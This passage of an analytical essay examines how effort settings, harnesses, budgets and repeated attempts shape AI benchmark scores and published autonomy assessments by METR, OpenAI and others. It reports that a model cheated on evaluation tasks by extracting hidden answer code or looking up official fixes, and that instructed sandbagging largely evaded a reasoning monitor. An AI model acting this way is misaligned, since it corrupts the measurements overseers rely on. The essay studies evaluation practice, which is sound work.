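| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

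Extra compute doesn't explain this gap. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter, which scored higher, used 49% fewer tokens in total. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness but only 0.6 in the adapter, where the score was already close to the maximum at low effort.

The adapter lets the model keep what it has already figured out. OpenAI had looked into the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped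 history with a summary, a step it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. It now publishes both kinds of result with labels. That seems right, since a customer who builds on OpenAI's interface will normally want the model to retain its reasoning, while a comparison with Claude or Gemini needs a common interface or an equally good adapter for each.

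Scores are misleading without their labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, the nearest comparison is Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 38.3%, though those scores come from different sets of games. Astra, the newer model, is clearly much better in either comparison, so in this case the mismatch exaggerated a real improvement.

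A harness can also contain part of the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a handcrafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on one they didn't. The developers had built their own understanding of the first game into the software. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is different because it adds no human knowledge of any particular game.

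### Five Erdős problems

The Astra results on open mathematics problems do involve much more compute. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 with one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Four other models solved none. Further attempts by Epoch AI raised Astra's total to 5 at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

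| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from the benchmark run on every attempt, always for less than $300. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. This suggests that the larger budget per attempt made the three additional solutions possible, and that many more $300 attempts might not have solved any additional problems. But Epoch AI also varied the agent's setup between attempts and tried some problems more often than others. It therefore keeps the five solved problems separate from Astra's official score, which remains 2 out of 68, or 3%.

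The selector matters less to a user here than almost anywhere else, because the Lean checker accepts correct proofs and rejects flawed ones. If one of many attempts succeeds, the user can keep that proof, but still has to pay for the failures. Based on the costs in the table, the successful attempts account for at most about $5,400 of the $220,000. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at the remaining problems without solving any. Someone who knew in advance which five problems to try, and which attempts would work, could have gotten all five proofs for about $1,600.

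When only the proof is published, readers see none of this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom echo the mathematician Terence Tao's objection that companies announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail, and often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used. The benchmark provides that information for Astra. It may still understate the model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

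### What outsiders can reproduce

Anyone can send the same request eight times to a model that is on sale, so parallel sampling needs no special access when the task comes with a checker, as programming and formal proof tasks often do. Epoch AI's agent and problem statements are public, so an outsider can repeat its benchmark run this way if the version of Astra on sale behaves like the one Epoch AI tested. Outsiders can also use the adapter harness, because retained reasoning and compaction are documented features of OpenAI's API. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Outsiders can't rerun ARC Prize's semi-private games, but they can try the same harness on the 25 public ones.

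Outsiders can sometimes get more from a model than its developer's own product does. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behavior, Dahal and colleagues at Meta scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5 in a harness they built, while the same model scored 58.0% in Codex. Both systems could make up to 1,200 model calls, though neither had to use them all. With Claude Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, however, the Meta harness scored 56.6% and a simpler version of it scored 62.7%, because planning used up calls that the simpler version could use for the work itself. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a similar approach in its contests. Entrants built programs around commercial models that used feedback to repeatedly improve a solution to one puzzle. The Deep Think dispute was partly about whether outsiders could do this, and research teams, at least, seem able to.

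In 2025, Anthropic's customers could sample many attempts and run the visible tests, but they didn't have the scoring model that chose the final answer. They would have had to train or prompt a replacement, with uncertain results. Customers also can't use reasoning levels that a developer hasn't released. TNW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, and that the higher score came from a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the lower number.

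Outsiders have the least information when the model itself is unreleased, as with the o3 preview. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, which came from a model it had not made available. Mathematicians can check the Lean proofs on their own computers, but they can't run the model to find out how often it fails or whether a customer's budget would have been enough.

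## Which settings published autonomy assessments used

Outsiders who can't run a model have to rely on what its assessors publish about how they ran it. Several assessments of whether a model could automate AI research omit the effort setting, and METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol also omits the budgets and the number of attempts. The conclusions may still be right, because assessors rarely rely on a single score. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a different effort setting would probably not have changed METR's conclusion about the model itself. It could more easily have changed METR's forecast for the following six months, which had a much smaller margin.

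### What the assessors disclosed

METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI reports its own assessments of Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It presents many of its results as charts, so the table's entries for these two cards cover only the text.

| Model and assessor | Effort | Thinking budget | Run budget | Attempts per task | Stronger mode | Conclusion |
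| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | not stated | not stated | 32 million tokens | not stated | not stated | Low risk from this model and from six more months of progress on trend |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | pro mode | Would not enable fully automated AI research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | several levels | not stated | 5 hours in one test, otherwise not stated | not stated | pro mode | Below the High level for self-improvement |
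| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | not stated | not stated | 5 hours in one test, otherwise not stated | not stated | Astra Pro; "Ultra" effort with up to 64 subagents | Below the High level for self-improvement |

OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version it calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness for outside assessors. METR also mentions running the model in its own harness. These details don't show how much reasoning or how many tokens the model was allowed.

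METR built its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its earlier assessment of GPT-5, in which it found it very unlikely that modest further development would lead to automated AI research or to an AI system that could sustain and copy itself without human control. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an 18% increase. The newer model had the larger token budget, since METR describes its 32 million tokens as the highest it had used. The increase is small enough that a difference in configuration could explain all of it, though METR's conclusion didn't depend on which model was better.

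Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 5 also relies on comparison with earlier models. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model doesn't cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and is "not close to substituting for" Anthropic's research staff. It describes the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. The evidence includes the model's place on a capability trajectory, internal measures of research acceleration, and test tasks. Such a comparison is as sensitive to configuration as a leaderboard. The card also reports multi-agent results on BrowseComp and ProgramBench, so Anthropic clearly can run Opus 5 as more than a single agent.

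Google is more specific about the mode it used. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think and found that the model reached no critical level in machine learning research.

### How METR chooses a token limit

Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures. It then runs each test task six times independently, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on tokens and time. Afterward, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this procedure but doesn't give figures for the limits or define what counts as enough tokens.

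Checking runs afterwards is a sensible way to find those that the limit cut off, but it can't identify an agent that planned its work around a small budget, or one that quit early and would have continued if the harness had prompted it.

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR plotted models' time horizons against the number of tokens used, counting every unfinished run at each point as a failure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made productive use of its 32 million tokens, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. METR concluded that the models it plotted were unlikely to gain from a larger budget. Some curves rise again at the end because the harness sends agents a reminder to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens.

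The figure of 32 million doesn't apply to other harnesses. OpenAI's interface lacked a parameter for requesting several generations in one call, so METR's harness used more tokens per action, presumably because it had to resend the same history for each generation. METR warns that such differences can make direct comparisons of token use between models misleading.

METR's list of models includes GPT-5.2 but doesn't give its effort setting. OpenAI offered the model at extra-high effort, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is for the strongest setting or a lower one. If METR used high rather than extra-high effort, the estimate would be weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 couldn't do something.

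Testing every setting would take a lot of work. A thousand runs of up to 32 million tokens each could use 32 billion tokens, which would cost $32,000 at an assumed $1 per million. Testing five effort levels could cost up to $160,000. Time may be the tighter constraint, because one evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR shared a preliminary report two days later, which left hardly any time to study effort levels.

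### How far GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score would have to move

METR assessed both the model and the six months of development that might follow it. To forecast those six months, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible time horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have been using a similar model internally 60 days before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

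METR believed that most ways of doing this calculation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for a catastrophe through either route it considered. It didn't say what level would be enough, so its assessment implies only that the threshold is somewhere above 20 hours.

The model's horizon would have to be 7.4 times as long to reach 20 hours, while the projected horizon would have to be only 1.5 times as long.

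These factors can be turned into success rates. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success on a task of length t, for a model with a 50% horizon of h, are

odds = (h / t)^b

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Since 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, b = log 4 / log(162/30), or about 0.82. If a change of configuration multiplies the horizon by k and leaves b alone, success on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes rises from 50% to

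k^b / (1 + k^b)

This is 84% with k = 7.4 and 58% with k = 1.5. A stronger configuration would have to add 34 points on these tasks to bring the model itself to 20 hours, but only 8 points to bring the forecast to 20 hours.

The known effects of effort are closer to the second number. In the Terminal-Bench runs by Sun and colleagues, moving from the high to the top setting changed six models' scores by −8 to +8 points, and much of that could be chance. The largest gain from the low to the top setting was 22 points. Higher effort could therefore plausibly have used up the margin in the forecast, particularly if METR ran the model well below its best setting, but it is unlikely to have produced a model with a 20-hour time horizon.

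METR's own checks changed the result by similar amounts. The last column of this table shows the projected 13 hours 25 minutes multiplied by the same factor as the horizon.

| Change | Time horizon | Factor | Projection for April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 h 42 min | 1.0 | 13 hours |
| Leave out 7 tasks with apparent faults | 3 h 28 min | 1.3 | 17 hours |
| Count successful cheating as success | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 | 19 hours |
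| Make both changes | 5 h 15 min | 1.9 | 26 hours |

The multiplication is crude because it assumes that earlier models' horizons would have grown by the same factor, so that the trend would be just as steep. METR found that this held when it removed the faulty tasks, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about as much. METR describes 5 hours 15 minutes as "still far from concerning", which seems right for the model it tested. But the same change would take the projection for six months later past 20 hours.

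Parallel attempts might matter even more. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If one success in several attempts were enough, GPT-5 would solve about two-thirds of them. Raising a model's success rate on such tasks from 50% to two-thirds raises its odds of success from 1 to 2, which, with b = 0.82, multiplies its horizon by 2^(1/0.82), or about 2.3. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max behaved the same way, its horizon would be a little over 6 hours and the projection about 31 hours. This gain applies only to work where someone can pick out the successful attempt.

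Too small a token budget is a less likely source of error for this model, because METR allowed 32 million tokens and saw little benefit after the first 5 million. An effect as large as the one AISI found on cyber tasks, where a larger budget increased the frontier time horizon sevenfold, would be enough to matter. METR's result is weaker evidence about later models, since newer models have tended to gain more from large budgets.

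### Why METR's conclusion would probably survive

METR had other reasons to expect low risk, and most of them don't depend on the exact horizon. For automated AI research, METR was concerned about a speedup of more than ten times, which it argues would require nearly full automation of engineering. In at least some areas, people probably need more than a tenth as long to review, correct and understand an agent's code as they would have needed to write it, which would keep the speedup in those areas below ten however fast the agent worked. An agent with a 50% horizon of 31 hours would still fail too often for people to stop checking its work.

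METR also tested the model on two projects that it estimates would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each project, though three of the five used an earlier version. If the ten attempts were independent and equally hard, ten failures would rule out a success rate above 26% with 95% confidence. This evidence is modest, but it comes directly from long tasks rather than from extending a trend.

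The remaining evidence includes METR's experience that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its benchmark. An earlier METR study found that early-2025 AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity benefit, even on short tasks, although models already had time horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treats the benchmark result as a rough upper bound. This argument is more sensitive to configuration than the one about code review, because a developer that put far more computation and engineering into its internal agents than METR did could narrow the gap between benchmark and real work.

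METR looked for a better harness, but OpenAI's Codex and a simple harness with automatic summarizing both appeared to do worse than its usual one. The estimated horizon in Codex was under an hour. These comparisons are rough because the tests used different sets of tasks. METR also estimated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best-performing agent on every task in the suite. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures are under 20 hours, even though picking the luckiest agent for each task after the fact biases them strongly upward.

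METR's later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol allows a rough check on the forecast. With cheating counted as failure, Sol's horizon in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, slightly below the upper bound METR had projected for April. But the task suite had changed since the forecast, and the other ways of scoring Sol give much larger numbers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends greatly on how METR scores such runs.

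| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy.

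The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the largest effect of effort or budget described so far is AISI's sevenfold increase on cyber tasks. METR was willing to hold the same conclusion at both 11 hours and 270 hours, so a different effort setting could hardly have changed it.

Effort may still have influenced the result by changing how often Sol cheated. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs by Sun and colleagues, Sol looked up the official fix far more often at xhigh effort than at low. If Sol behaves similarly on METR's tasks, more effort could shorten its horizon under the standard method, which counts cheating as failure, and lengthen it if cheating counts as success. METR mentions that the harness's prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Readers would need the effort setting to know whether Sol's unusual cheating rate reflects the model or the way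 METR ran it.

METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the settings used for OpenAI's benchmarks, which METR's post doesn't report. A gain of a few points from more effort wouldn't overturn the conclusion, but it would fail if some realistic configuration made Sol far better than its competitors. The trend can't rule out a large jump from a laboratory that runs hundreds of agents in parallel, because it comes from models run in ordinary test configurations.

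OpenAI's scores for Sol are unusually informative about effort because the GPT-5.6 card replaced single scores with curves over several effort levels, to show what a model can do and how much effort it takes. On PostTrainBench Lite, where an agent has five hours to improve a small language model, higher effort sometimes lowered scores because models optimized too narrowly against the evaluation. Testing only at the highest effort would have underestimated the models in those cases.

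### GPT-6 Astra's two kinds of test

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous cyber abilities with a much heavier configuration than it describes for its AI research tests. In one cyber test, it ran Astra in Codex at "Ultra" effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents, while experts watched without offering ideas. After 29 hours the agents had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts found it lacked some of the protections in the public version of the browser. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. This was part of the evidence for Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

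OpenAI used five automated tests to assess AI self-improvement. It gives no comparable account of a long run with many subagents. Several of the tests have tight limits. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours instead of the full version's ten. Agents get one GPU in the NanoGPT test, which resembles the speedrun in METR's expenditure study. METR let its agents work for up to five days.

In another test, based on machine learning competitions, OpenAI used what it calls a test-time compute harness to produce a set of good solutions, then ranked solutions made without the harness against that set. The resulting score is useful for comparing models, but the models were tested without a tool that OpenAI has and that presumably improves their work.

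The card's text gives one self-improvement score for Astra, which solved 32 of 41 bugs (78.05%) from OpenAI's own research experiments. Experienced researchers had originally taken hours to days to fix these bugs. OpenAI reports that the score is below its indicative threshold for the High level.

The text doesn't give the threshold, so it isn't clear how far below it Astra scored. The size of the gap matters a lot because each bug is worth 2.4 points. If the threshold were 85%, Astra would exceed it by solving 3 more bugs. That is a gain of 7 points, which is about one standard error for a test of this size and well within what some models gain from more effort or a second attempt. If the threshold were 95%, Astra would need 7 more bugs, and a change of setting would be less likely to close the gap.

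Crossing this threshold might not change OpenAI's conclusion, since this is only one of five tests. OpenAI also notes that the NanoGPT task doesn't show that a model could design and run training at frontier scale, and accepts that "longer rollouts" or other harnesses could bring out more capability. But readers can't judge how close the overall decision was.

At any reasoning setting, a low score could also reflect deliberate underperformance that a monitor misses. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught under 11% of cases on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and none on a set of programming tasks. These experiments show what Astra can do on instruction and are not evidence that it held back in the real tests, but they make a low score somewhat weaker evidence of limited ability than it used to be. METR's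 case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had relied partly on reading the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure.

### Headline scores and risk scores

OpenAI notes under the benchmark tables in Astra's launch announcement that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the effort level can differ between rows and between models in the same row. This is a reasonable way to present what each model can do, but it favors models tested at many levels. If a model's true score were 50% at each of five levels, and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five scores would average about 52.3%.

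The figures OpenAI emphasizes for a single benchmark can be based on different numbers of attempts. Astra scored 88.0% in the launch table on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software, with one attempt per problem. In the system card, OpenAI compares the models on the share of problems solved within four attempts, and Astra's score is 99.2%. OpenAI labels both figures. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort level tested, so the choice of effort made no difference.

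The launch announcement also introduces GPT-6 Astra Pro on some plans. OpenAI has not always evaluated such modes in full. GPT-5.5 Pro was GPT-5.5 with parallel test-time compute added, and OpenAI ran its default evaluations on GPT-5.5, generally treating the safety results as strong proxies for Pro. This is plausible for responses to harmful requests but less convincing for capabilities, because the extra compute is meant to make the model more capable.

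### Staff surveys and observed use

A change of harness pushed Claude Opus 4.6 past the threshold on one of the research tasks Anthropic used to assess it. The task's threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. It still concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for automated research. By then, Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions, because the tests had become too easy for the models.

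Employees use a model for real research with whatever effort settings and internal tools they have, so a survey of them reflects the developer's own configuration, which a benchmark would have to reproduce. But the sixteen respondents are a small sample, they work for the company whose model they are judging, and they may not have tried the most expensive ways of running it. A survey also can't easily detect an ability that appears only after a week of parallel work if nobody has yet paid for such a run.

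Records of actual use are harder to distort. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization used "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor". OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

The figure of 3.1 measures how much the agents worked, not how much they achieved. Suppose an agent-workday adds as much to research as a fraction f of a human workday. Total output per human workday is then 1 + 3.1f. If f is 0.1, agents raise output by 31%. To double output, f would have to be about 0.32. Nobody outside OpenAI knows f, and the formula ignores the time people spend directing and checking the agents. But a developer that tracked f could estimate its research speedup in the configuration that matters most, regardless of the result of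 a benchmark run at medium effort.

### What developers tell their assessors

Outside assessors depend on the developer to tell them about better configurations. Before finishing its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions. In its answers, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance". METR did not verify the answers independently and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

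The word "drastically" could exclude improvements that matter, because some of the margins are small. A private harness that lengthened the model's time horizon by half might not count as a drastic improvement, but it would be enough to bring METR's forecast to 20 hours. It would be more useful to ask how large the largest known improvement is and what it takes to obtain it.

METR works under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions in response. It also warns readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on nonpublic information. Confidentiality is a poor reason to omit the effort setting, token limit and number of attempts for a model that anyone can buy, though it may justify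 withholding details of an internal tool. METR writes that it is free to publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on public information.
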